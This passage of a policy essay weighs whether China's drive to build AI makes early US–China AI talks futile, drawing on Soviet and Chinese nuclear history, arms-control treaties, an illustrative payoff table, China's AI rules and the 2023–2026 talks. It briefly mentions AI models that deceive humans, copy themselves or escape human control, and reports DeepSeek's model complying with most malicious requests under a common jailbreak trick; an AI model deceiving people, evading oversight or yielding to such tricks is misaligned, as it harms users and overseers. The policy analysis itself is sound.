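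If Beijing decided that the first country to build self-improving AI would stay ahead for good, the AI race would have an end point, and Stalin's decision to build the bomb would become a better guide to its behaviour. The chip effort already has something like an end point, a supply chain with no foreign links, but the standard rises every time TSMC or ASML improves its products. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) treats building a strong chip sector as a permanent national task that needs "long-term strategic patience".

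**Companies.** Stalin could have ended the Soviet bomb project by order, and Xi could end China's EUV project the same way. But Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek build models because they expect to make money from them, and they would do so without a national plan. In one respect this supports the futility claim, because the companies would still have customers whatever the United States offered the Chinese government.

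The comparison fails on regulation. The Chinese government already requires companies to submit some AI products for security assessment, and the companies continue to sell them. A company can accept a rule that also applies to its competitors. Nobody could have regulated Khariton's laboratory this way, because the bomb was its only product.

China's AI development is more open than the Soviet bomb project was. Soviet bomb laboratories did not appear on maps, and Stalin would not open his country to inspectors. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. A foreign laboratory can therefore test a published Chinese model for dangerous abilities without entering China or asking permission.

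This openness covers only what companies choose to release. It does not extend to unreleased models or the Chinese army's use of AI, and Beijing keeps the chip programme's most sensitive work as secret as it can. Publication also creates a danger, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, and a criminal in either country could misuse a model from the other. Truman and Stalin had no equivalent problem, because neither released his weapons to the public. The danger from published models gives Washington and Beijing a reason to hold talks on risk, regardless of who is ahead.

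The comparison fails on access to the rival's goods. Stalin needed uranium ore, pure graphite and chemical plants, and the United States was not selling him any of them. Chinese companies still buy, rent and smuggle American computing power in very large amounts, so the United States can offer or withhold something they want now, which it could not do with the Soviet programme.

This difference most weakens the futility claim, which assumes that no offer matters. But American leverage has limits. Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington approved, even though Chinese companies wanted them. Each time Washington cuts off a supply, it also gives Beijing another reason to become self-reliant, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its technical experts from China in 1960.

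### China's own bomb

Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but he wanted one. During Mao's first visit to Moscow, in early 1950, Stalin showed him a film of the Soviet test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, the visit left Mao more determined to have Chinese weapons. The United States gave him a further reason when it threatened China with nuclear attack during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55.

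In October 1954 Mao asked Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, for help with nuclear weapons. The request surprised Khrushchev. He advised Mao to spend the money on the economy, since the Soviet Union already provided nuclear protection, and offered only a small research reactor. Mao accepted the reactor but still wanted a bomb, even though Soviet protection gave China much of the same security at almost none of the expense.

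On 15 January 1955, China's party leaders met to hear the minister of geology and the physicist Qian Sanqiang report on uranium and nuclear physics. Mao said that China must succeed now that it had Soviet help, and that it could also succeed "even if we do it ourselves". They approved a weapons programme code-named 02. For the next two years the Soviet Union supplied reactors, training and uranium prospectors for peaceful purposes, and Mao used them to prepare for the bomb.

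In October 1957, Moscow agreed to help China with the weapon itself. It promised equipment for enriching uranium and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev did this in return for Mao's political support. Khrushchev's colleagues had tried to remove him that June, and Mao had quickly taken his side.

The friendship did not last. In the summer of 1958 China shelled the Taiwan-held island of Jinmen without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to worry about what Mao might do with nuclear weapons. The Chinese also recovered an unexploded American missile and took months to hand it over to Soviet experts. It arrived without its heat-seeking sensor, the most valuable part.

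Moscow started to stall. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the teaching model, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. By one Russian account, the loaded railway cars sat under guard for about half a year, but the order to send them never came. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership approved a letter suspending delivery. The leaders argued that the nuclear test ban talks then under way with the United States and Britain might collapse if the West found out about the delivery. They said they would reconsider in two years.

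Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told officials the next month that China would "start from the very beginning", and allowed eight years for the job. Beijing named the project 596, after the year and month of the letter. Workers wore the number on their badges, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

By late August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete, and nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. In 1961 and 1962, during the famine, senior officials argued over whether to continue developing nuclear weapons and missiles. They went ahead, and China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

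Shen and Xia judge that the Soviet cut-off of nuclear aid may have slowed China considerably, but that it did not change Mao's determination and may have strengthened it. They also think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called breaking the promise a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow without any leverage.

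Critics' complaint about American chip controls also applies to Moscow's nuclear aid to China. In both cases the supplier first helped to build up a Chinese industry and then tried to hold it back, and Beijing concluded that it could not rely on foreigners. But Mao had wanted an independent bomb since at least 1950, well before Moscow withdrew its help. The claim that such restrictions are futile holds up fairly well here, since Moscow offered protection, then technology, then a delay, and Mao took what was useful and kept going. The Soviet Union's own bomb programme offers no lesson about losing a supplier, because Stalin never had an American one.

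### "Two bombs, one satellite" as a model for chips

In 1999 the Chinese government awarded medals to 23 scientists for work it called "two bombs, one satellite", the development of nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite under Mao. The party sees this work as proof that a poor country under foreign pressure can master the most advanced technology if the state concentrates people and money on it.

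Xi has applied this lesson to chips, invoking the method more than the slogan. In September 2022, a month before Washington's first nationwide chip controls, he told senior officials to pool their resources for breakthroughs in critical technology. Time reported that he called for the "whole nation system" used for the nuclear and space programmes. His 2025 speech on AI used an updated version of this phrase, translated there as "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". Xi also treats the results as national achievements. In his New Year address at the end of 2025, he praised Chinese AI models and chip research alongside a new aircraft carrier, according to Fortune (2025).

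The history of Chinese chips is a reason to doubt that the bomb program is a good model for them. The government first included semiconductors in its state planning in 1956, as the Hoover Institution notes, only a year after Mao decided to build the bomb. China had the bomb within ten years, but after seventy years it is still trying to catch up in chips, even though the same kind of state has backed both efforts.

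Project 596 had to make one device work once, whatever the expense, and was aiming for a design almost twenty years old. A chipmaker has to produce millions of good chips at a price customers will pay, while its competitors keep improving theirs. The whole-nation system is well suited to building a prototype EUV machine, but less obviously suited to running a thousand reliable ones. China's bomb is therefore stronger evidence that Beijing will persist with chips than that it will succeed.

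### From denouncing treaties to signing them

China rejected every attempt to limit the bomb while it was building one. When the Soviet Union asked China in 1959 for its view on the spread of nuclear weapons, China replied that it expected the Soviets to deliver what they had promised.

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty would have forbidden China's first test, which took place in the atmosphere, on top of a tower, about fifteen months later. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* describes the counter-proposal that Beijing published six days after the agreement. Under it, every country would give up nuclear weapons completely, starting with the removal of foreign bases and an end to all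 tests, including those underground. Like Gromyko's plan of 1946, the proposal would have required the most from countries that already had nuclear weapons.

On the day of its first nuclear test, China called the 1963 test ban treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the monopoly of three powers. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) also frankly explains why China wanted the bomb, and Stalin could have given the same reason: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty."

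But in the 1964 statement China also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and proposed that all nuclear powers promise not to use them. China gave up little by making its promise, since it had carried out only one test and no other government could verify the pledge. Still, Beijing has repeated it ever since, and Gallagher argues that Chinese officials take such declarations more seriously than Americans do. Chinese officials have historically put more value on stated intentions and rules of behaviour, while Washington has wanted numerical limits and detailed inspection. An American negotiator who counts only agreements with limits and inspection could therefore think that Beijing is refusing everything.

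China initially stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bars the other members from having them. Zhan (2022) explains in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* that China objected to a monopoly by the two superpowers. It joined in March 1992, after the Cold War had ended and its own standing had risen, and it could keep all its warheads because it was one of the five.

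The 1996 test ban required more. China had declared its support for a complete ban in October 1993 but kept testing during the negotiations. China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced a test on 8 June and reaffirmed the country's support for the ban in the next paragraph. China carried out its last declared test on 29 July and signed the treaty in September.

Convenience alone may not explain why China signed the test-ban treaty as soon as it had finished testing. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* describes China as the only one of the five nuclear powers that still had a need to test. The Arms Control Association counts 45 Chinese tests, against more than a thousand by the United States. Arnett, writing for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance a "watershed" in its arms control policy. China also accepted that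 the treaty needed remote monitoring and on-site inspections, though it argued over how they should work.

Beijing may have changed its position because it had an arsenal by then. It accepted limits a little over 27 years after its first test in one case and almost 32 in the other. Gallagher rejects the idea that China first had to match the United States, which it never came close to doing. She finds that progress came when Chinese leaders believed the other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas about security. Both explanations fit the same few events, so it is hard to choose between them. Under either one, if a cap on AI computing power were proposed today, China's position would be more like its position in 1963 than in 1996, because it is still well behind and would be agreeing to stay there.

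China's arms control record since 1996 is mixed. It has not ratified the test ban, and neither has the United States. China's arsenal grew from 240 warheads in 2011 to about 410 in early 2023, according to the Arms Control Association, and recent estimates are around 620. China has resisted American requests for talks on that growth, though in January 2022 it joined the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council in stating that nobody can win a nuclear war.

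Washington now suspects China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect. A "decoupled" bomb is set off in a large underground space, which muffles the shock. *Holding the line* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, celebrates thirty years without a test as a sign of China's restraint and reliability. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments had nonetheless been holding quiet talks about China's growing arsenal.

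## Does a rival's determination to build make early talks futile?

A rival's determination to build makes talks futile if they aim to persuade it to forgo the technology. It matters less in talks about limits, which depend more on the rival's position in the race. It gives little reason to expect talks about shared dangers to fail, since a state can act against those dangers without building any less.

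### Renunciation

Stalin kept building the bomb through every American proposal that reached him, and Mao kept building his both when Moscow offered protection and when it withdrew its help. These are only two cases, but *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) covers more and finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

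A state may break a ban on a weapon even when it has a substitute. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapon but had no inspectors. It could give up biological weapons because its nuclear arsenal could already do most of what they might have done. Moscow then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as the Russian government admitted in 1992.

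The futility claim, however, assumes that the rival will build "the technology", and a government determined to have a strong AI industry may not be determined to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop only superintelligence, and only until someone can develop it safely. The paper proposes phasing the agreement in and describes ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. Beijing has not made superintelligence a goal, and there is less evidence that it would refuse this treaty than that it would refuse to stop making chips. It would still have to let others monitor its data centres and trust the Americans, who are ahead, to hold back too. Similar demands helped defeat the plans of 1946.

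### Limits

Both sides need something to count before they can agree on a limit. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped warships by tonnage, and R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest. Baker (2023), reviewed by Hatz, argues that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. AI Frontiers is more doubtful, because chips may stop being the bottleneck if enormous training runs stop producing much better models.

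A state would also give up more by accepting a cap on AI than by accepting a cap on warheads. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack and hit back, further ones add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops adding to a state's power. A government that accepted a cap on AI would therefore give up something useful for as long as the cap lasted.

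Whether rivals will agree to limits depends largely on who is ahead. China has far less compute than the United States, so a cap that let both reach the same level would favour China, and Washington would probably reject it. Beijing would probably reject a freeze on the present ratio, which would favour the United States. McGuire doubts that China will make a deal while it hopes to catch up, and that may well be right about limits. But this doubt rests on China being behind. If China reached parity, Beijing could be just as determined to build and still agree to a deal.

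### A small example, with invented numbers

Risk talks are easiest to understand with some arithmetic. The following numbers are only an illustration.

Two states, A and B, will both build frontier AI whatever happens. Each is considering a safety measure, such as testing every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A state that adopts the measure loses 15 points. Each adoption also cuts both states' expected losses by 10 points, since an epidemic that started in one country would reach the other. If only one state adopts the measure, it loses another 5 points in competitive position and its rival gains 5.

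Adopting alone therefore costs a state 20 and saves it 10. Adopting together costs each state 15 and saves it 20. The table shows how each state does compared with a world in which neither adopts:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +5, B +5 | A −10, B +15 |
| **A does not adopt** | A +15, B −10 | 0 for both |

Both states do better by adopting the measure together than by doing nothing. But if B adopts it, A ends up with 15 instead of 5 by dropping it, and B has the same incentive if A adopts. A promise alone won't hold, so the deal needs either verification or repeated dealings.

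Suppose the two states face this choice every year, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. An honest state gains 5 a year, while a cheat gains 15 in the first year and nothing after, so the honest state is ahead in total from the fourth year on. Inspection helps by shortening the time in which a cheat can benefit. But if one state expects to win the race outright next year, the later years are worth little to it and it may cheat anyway.

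How much each state must give up to adopt the measure also matters. If it is less than 5, each state gains by adopting the measure whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" relies on measures of this kind. If it is between 5 and 20, the states need a deal. Above 20, no deal is worth having, because adopting the measure together saves each state only 20.

How badly either state wants to build doesn't affect these calculations, because both build in all four boxes. But B might refuse a joint deal if it didn't believe in the danger. If B thought each adoption would cut its expected loss by only 6, it would expect to give up 15 in a joint deal to avoid a loss of 12, and would refuse. Stalin was probably in this position in 1946, since he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects.

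There is some evidence that influential people in China take the dangers of AI more seriously than that. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and leading experts in both countries. People in both talked about AI escaping human control and about "intelligence explosions". In 2024, a Chinese standards body told AI providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin were looking for such statements, so their collection can't show how common the concern is. The Chinese standard also lists content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main security risks, and the US is unlikely to help China address that risk.

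The example assumes that the safety measure works. Hatz describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If so, the saving of 10 could disappear, and negotiators would need to choose measures that don't encourage this.

### What Moscow signed while it kept building

The Soviet Union never stopped building nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It signed several agreements about them anyway.

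| Agreement | What Moscow accepted | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct teleprinter link to Washington | Everything it was doing before |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Test underground and build more bombs |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Not to help other countries get the bomb | Keep and enlarge its own arsenal |
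| Strategic arms agreements, May 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, and a low cap on missile defences | Put more warheads on each missile |

The agreements of 1963 to 1972 did little to slow the Soviet build-up. By the usual public estimates, the arsenal grew from about 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cites the dangerous years after the arms talks as one reason to return to the ambitions of the 1940s. But the agreements gave the two governments a quick way to talk in a crisis, ended most radioactive fallout from their tests, and made it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

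Much had changed since 1946. Stalin had died in 1953. In October 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The hotline was a direct response to those delays. The crisis also made both leaders more willing to settle for a partial test ban.

Inspection was also less of an obstacle. The two sides had never agreed on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the 1963 treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. By 1972 both could count missile launchers by satellite, so the freeze did not require Moscow to open the country to inspectors, as the Baruch Plan would have.

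The military balance had shifted as well, but only in time for the later agreements. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight warheads for every Soviet one, so the Soviet Union was still far behind when it agreed to the hotline and the test ban. It accepted a freeze on its missile launchers only after it had reached rough parity, around 1970. This order fits the different aims of the talks, because the early measures required Moscow to give up little, while an earlier freeze on its main weapons would have kept it behind.

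The Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a different interest that the United States and the Soviet Union shared, keeping the bomb from other countries. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), American promises to protect allies helped dissuade them from seeking their own weapons and helped shape the US–Soviet agreement behind the treaty. The two countries could cooperate to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though both intended to keep building their own. Washington and Beijing may have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous uses of AI from terrorists.

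### Did agreement have to wait for mutual vulnerability?

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the timing in a RAND report, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

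This is a serious argument against expecting much from early talks, and it fits the 1972 limits as well as the treaty it was made about. It also fits 1963 if vulnerability doesn't require parity. The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons than the United States at the time of the Cuban missile crisis, but it had enough to frighten Kennedy.

By that standard, the United States and China may already be vulnerable enough. Both have nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that human-level AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Fearon is more worried that such AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people, a danger that both governments would face. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that fast development is already leading companies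 to cut corners. A resulting accident might also harm other countries.

If governments postpone all talks until China has caught up, they may begin them when the race is most dangerous. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a race is particularly risky when the competitors are closely matched.

Boudreaux and colleagues also don't say how the powers would reach a shared understanding. One obvious way is to talk, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* recommends a dialogue for roughly that purpose, in which the two governments would compare views of the dangers and possible countermeasures without negotiating specific outcomes. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security, argue more broadly for sustained talks despite the rivalry.

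### What rivals have been willing to share

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) looks at American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China, some of which failed. According to Hatz's summary, sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation as well as trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

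Ding applies this to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". The original permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. A government can tell a rival that such locks exist, and are worth having, without revealing much. Helping the rival to fit one would reveal more, because the engineers would have to discuss how the weapon works.

The same is probably true of AI. It is easy to pass on a warning that criminals have found a way around a common safeguard, but harder to share a safeguard built into a model's training, because explaining it could reveal how a company trains its models. Ding's finding suggests that early talks between suspicious rivals should start with warnings and simple rules.

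In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a simple rule, that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Agreement was easier because neither side had to show the other anything, but for the same reason neither can easily check that the other is keeping the promise.

### Would Beijing use talks to stall, or to get chips?

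Hawks in Washington worry that China has reason to give up very little and to drag out negotiations while nothing changes, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. They also worry that either government might want talks for show, to look responsible or to put off binding rules.

Stalling in talks does harm only if the other side holds back while it waits, and so far Washington hasn't held back. It published its rule on rented compute only days before the Trump–Xi summit of November 2026. A future president might be more reluctant to upset a dialogue, but that risk justifies setting a deadline for results rather than refusing to talk.

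The second worry, which McGuire shares, is that Beijing will demand chips. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that some American experts already argue a safety dialogue would require looser chip controls, while others think it would require keeping or tightening them. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports signs that Chinese officials already complained about the controls at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

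The usual reply to the claim that early talks are futile is to propose talks that don't require either side to trade anything. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI systems. They would exclude export controls, policy on open models and access to American models. McGuire also proposes a narrow dialogue, but would combine it with much tighter export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander see export controls as "a policy of the past".

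MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, gives another reason to worry less, which is that Beijing does not want to depend on American chips. The same determination that supposedly makes talks pointless also makes American chips less tempting to bargain for. But Beijing might still bargain hard for the high-bandwidth memory it needs to make its own chips.

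Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds contradictions on both sides, and notes that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. It worries that this kind of retaliation, which China also practises, could undermine the dialogue. Keeping chips off the agenda works only if Beijing is willing to discuss safety while Washington keeps restricting its chip supply, and Beijing may at some point refuse.

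R Street wants the Americans to talk but sign nothing, partly because it doesn't trust finance officials to negotiate technical commitments. This avoids a bad deal, but in the example it also limits the two sides to measures that cost less than 5, which each would adopt alone once it knew about them. A measure that costs 15 needs some kind of commitment.

### Could safety talks leak capability?

New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the growth of China's nuclear industry to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology, and says that Chinese officials put the industry's expansion ahead of its safety. If China approaches AI the same way, an American engineer who explained how to make a model safer might mostly help China build a better one.

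Any attempt at cooperation risks technological losses, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, but the risk varies a great deal with the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival and assesses each of four areas of safety research against them, which seems more useful than a single verdict on all cooperation. Sheehan's rule of thumb allows similar case-by-case judgments about individual techniques.

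Leaks also add to the drawbacks of a deal. If a measure's drawbacks amount to 15 and joining it would hand the rival an advantage worth 6, the total rises to 21, and the measure is no longer worth adopting. Officials would need people at the talks who can identify such measures. R Street complains that in 2024 Beijing sent diplomats without technical expertise, and MacCarthy and Schonander want both delegations to pair senior officials with experts.

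### Will a state that is behind agree to anything?

A rival determined to build will probably refuse to slow down, at least on terms that keep it behind, as China refused the 1963 test ban. This is a strong objection to a cap on compute today.

A rival's determination to build is a much weaker argument against risk talks, since these don't require anyone to slow down. The Soviet Union agreed to the hotline when it was far behind. A follower may have more to gain from exchanging warnings, because the leader is likely to meet new dangers first. The leader also gains the insight into its rival that Chow's former officials valued.

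Some safety measures do slow a developer down, however. Testing takes time, and a company that is three months behind may be unwilling to delay its release by another month to run tests. If the side that is behind counts that delay as a loss, it may decide that a deal is not worth making. Talks about risk will therefore probably go better on warnings and crisis communication than on mandatory delays before release.

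### Fourteen years is a long time

The hotline and the test ban came almost fourteen years after the first Soviet bomb, and the 1972 arms limits nearly twenty-three years after. If AI keeps advancing at close to its present speed, agreements that come that late may be useless. People who want early talks with China should admit that no early US–Soviet agreement clearly reduced the danger.

There was some cooperation in between. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that the test-ban and non-proliferation regimes eventually followed the failure of the Baruch Plan, and that the Cold War rivals also came to share safety technologies. Moscow joined the new International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Moscow, Washington and London all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, but Moscow resumed in 1961. A 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack ended without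 agreement.

The test-ban talks were useful even though they kept failing. They began in 1958 and broke down repeatedly for almost five years, mostly over inspections. When Kennedy and Khrushchev decided after the Cuban missile crisis that they wanted a treaty, their negotiators finished it in Moscow in under two weeks. This was possible because both governments already knew which tests they could detect from a distance and which inspections the other side would refuse.

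For AI, such preparation might mean agreeing in advance whom to call when a model escapes its developer's control, or what evidence would persuade each side that the other had not caused an accident on purpose. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes experts from both countries already discussing shared dangers informally, while the two governments seemed to have little interest in compromise. Such preparation may never be needed, but it would be hard to do during a crisis.

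## Has Beijing been willing to discuss AI risks while it builds?

Beijing has been willing to discuss AI risks, but so far it has agreed to little beyond talks. Chinese officials discussed the risks with the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024 and with the Trump administration in 2026, when the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has accepted an obligation that would let the other verify its compliance.

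China's domestic rules offer mixed evidence that its diplomacy on AI risks is sincere. They are relevant because a government that fears a danger usually does something about it at home.

### What China requires at home

China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar products are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. To offer such a product to the public in mainland China, a company generally has to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator. The company tests the model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials test the model with their own questions. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

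A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. Companies must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse.

The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with making a weapon of mass destruction. The drafters warned companies about both in the passage on deceptive and self-copying models that Wasil and Durgin noticed, but included no test for either.

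The rules also apply too late to prevent some of the worst accidents. They cover products offered to the public and exempt research and internal use, so a company could run a dangerous AI agent on its own servers without registering anything. They don't apply to a model's weights once someone abroad has downloaded them.

The standards committee behind the 2024 test addressed the most serious dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. In the second version, published in September 2025, the committee warned that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and added a principle about preventing loss of control. But the framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state in general terms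 to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no specific test for developers to pass.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes, for public services | Not covered | Not covered specifically |
| Technical standard, 2024 | Not formally, but regulators use it for registration | A warning, no test | A warning, no test |
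| Company commitments, 2024 | No | In general terms | In general terms |
| Safety framework, 2025 version | No | Covered | Covered |

### The safety body, the companies and the tests

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, and it deals with other countries' AI safety institutes. It has no power to demand a model for testing or delay a release. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that it had mostly represented China abroad.

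In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to have teams attack their own models to find weaknesses, and to be more open about safety. They did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before they held it back. Zhipu had gone further in May 2024 by signing international commitments in Seoul that ask companies to define and publish such thresholds.

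In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded leading developers on safety. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D-minus. The best American companies got only a C-plus, and Meta also got a D, so the gap is partly between the top three American companies and everyone else.

In September 2025 a testing centre in the US Commerce Department reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The department also runs the export controls against China, so it was hardly a neutral judge, but DeepSeek's own results are consistent with its finding. In a paper in *Nature* that month, DeepSeek's researchers rated the safety of the bare model as moderate. They rated it higher with a separate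 filter screening the conversation, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave that filter out.

Some of the most serious Chinese work on AI risks comes from the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it proposed "red lines" for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. It then tested Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed these lines. All these tests are about a year old or more, and models have become far more capable since.

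On this evidence, Chinese officials take the worst dangers seriously enough to include them in guidance, but by the end of 2025 they had not required companies to test for them. This is still much more attention than the 2017 plan gave them with its single mention of "robot alienation".

### The talks so far

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI risks | The Geneva talks, six months later |
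| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing that they published jointly | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | That humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No public arrangement for checking it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | Xi's visit to Washington |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No public sign that the channel is running |
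| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | No published text |

In November 2023, China and the United States were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI directly.

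The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Both sides described the talks as constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is the best result of this period. In early May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France already had. In Lima that November, Xi agreed with Biden on a version of this, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. Beijing had not made this promise before Washington asked, although it probably didn't have to change its plans to do so, since there is no sign that it ever planned to let a machine launch its missiles.

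Then the official AI talks lapsed. Trump took office in January 2025, and the two governments spent most of that year fighting over tariffs, rare earths and chips.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) begins with the two leaders' agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability" and announces that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Outside experts had urged the two leaders to make the shared risks of AI a priority in Beijing, but the first session on AI, by the Chinese commerce ministry's count, came four months later.

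### Washington, September 2026

The AI session took place the weekend before Xi's state visit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng to prepare for the visit. Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the plan included an emergency line and that the two sides wanted a common view of major AI risks, such as agents that escape control.

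The commerce ministry's spokesperson described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) shows that the talks also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade deal. Discussing AI within the trade talks helps because those talks have senior people in charge and a reason to keep meeting. But the people discussing runaway AI agents are also negotiating tariffs, which makes it harder to separate safety from everything else each side wants, including chips.

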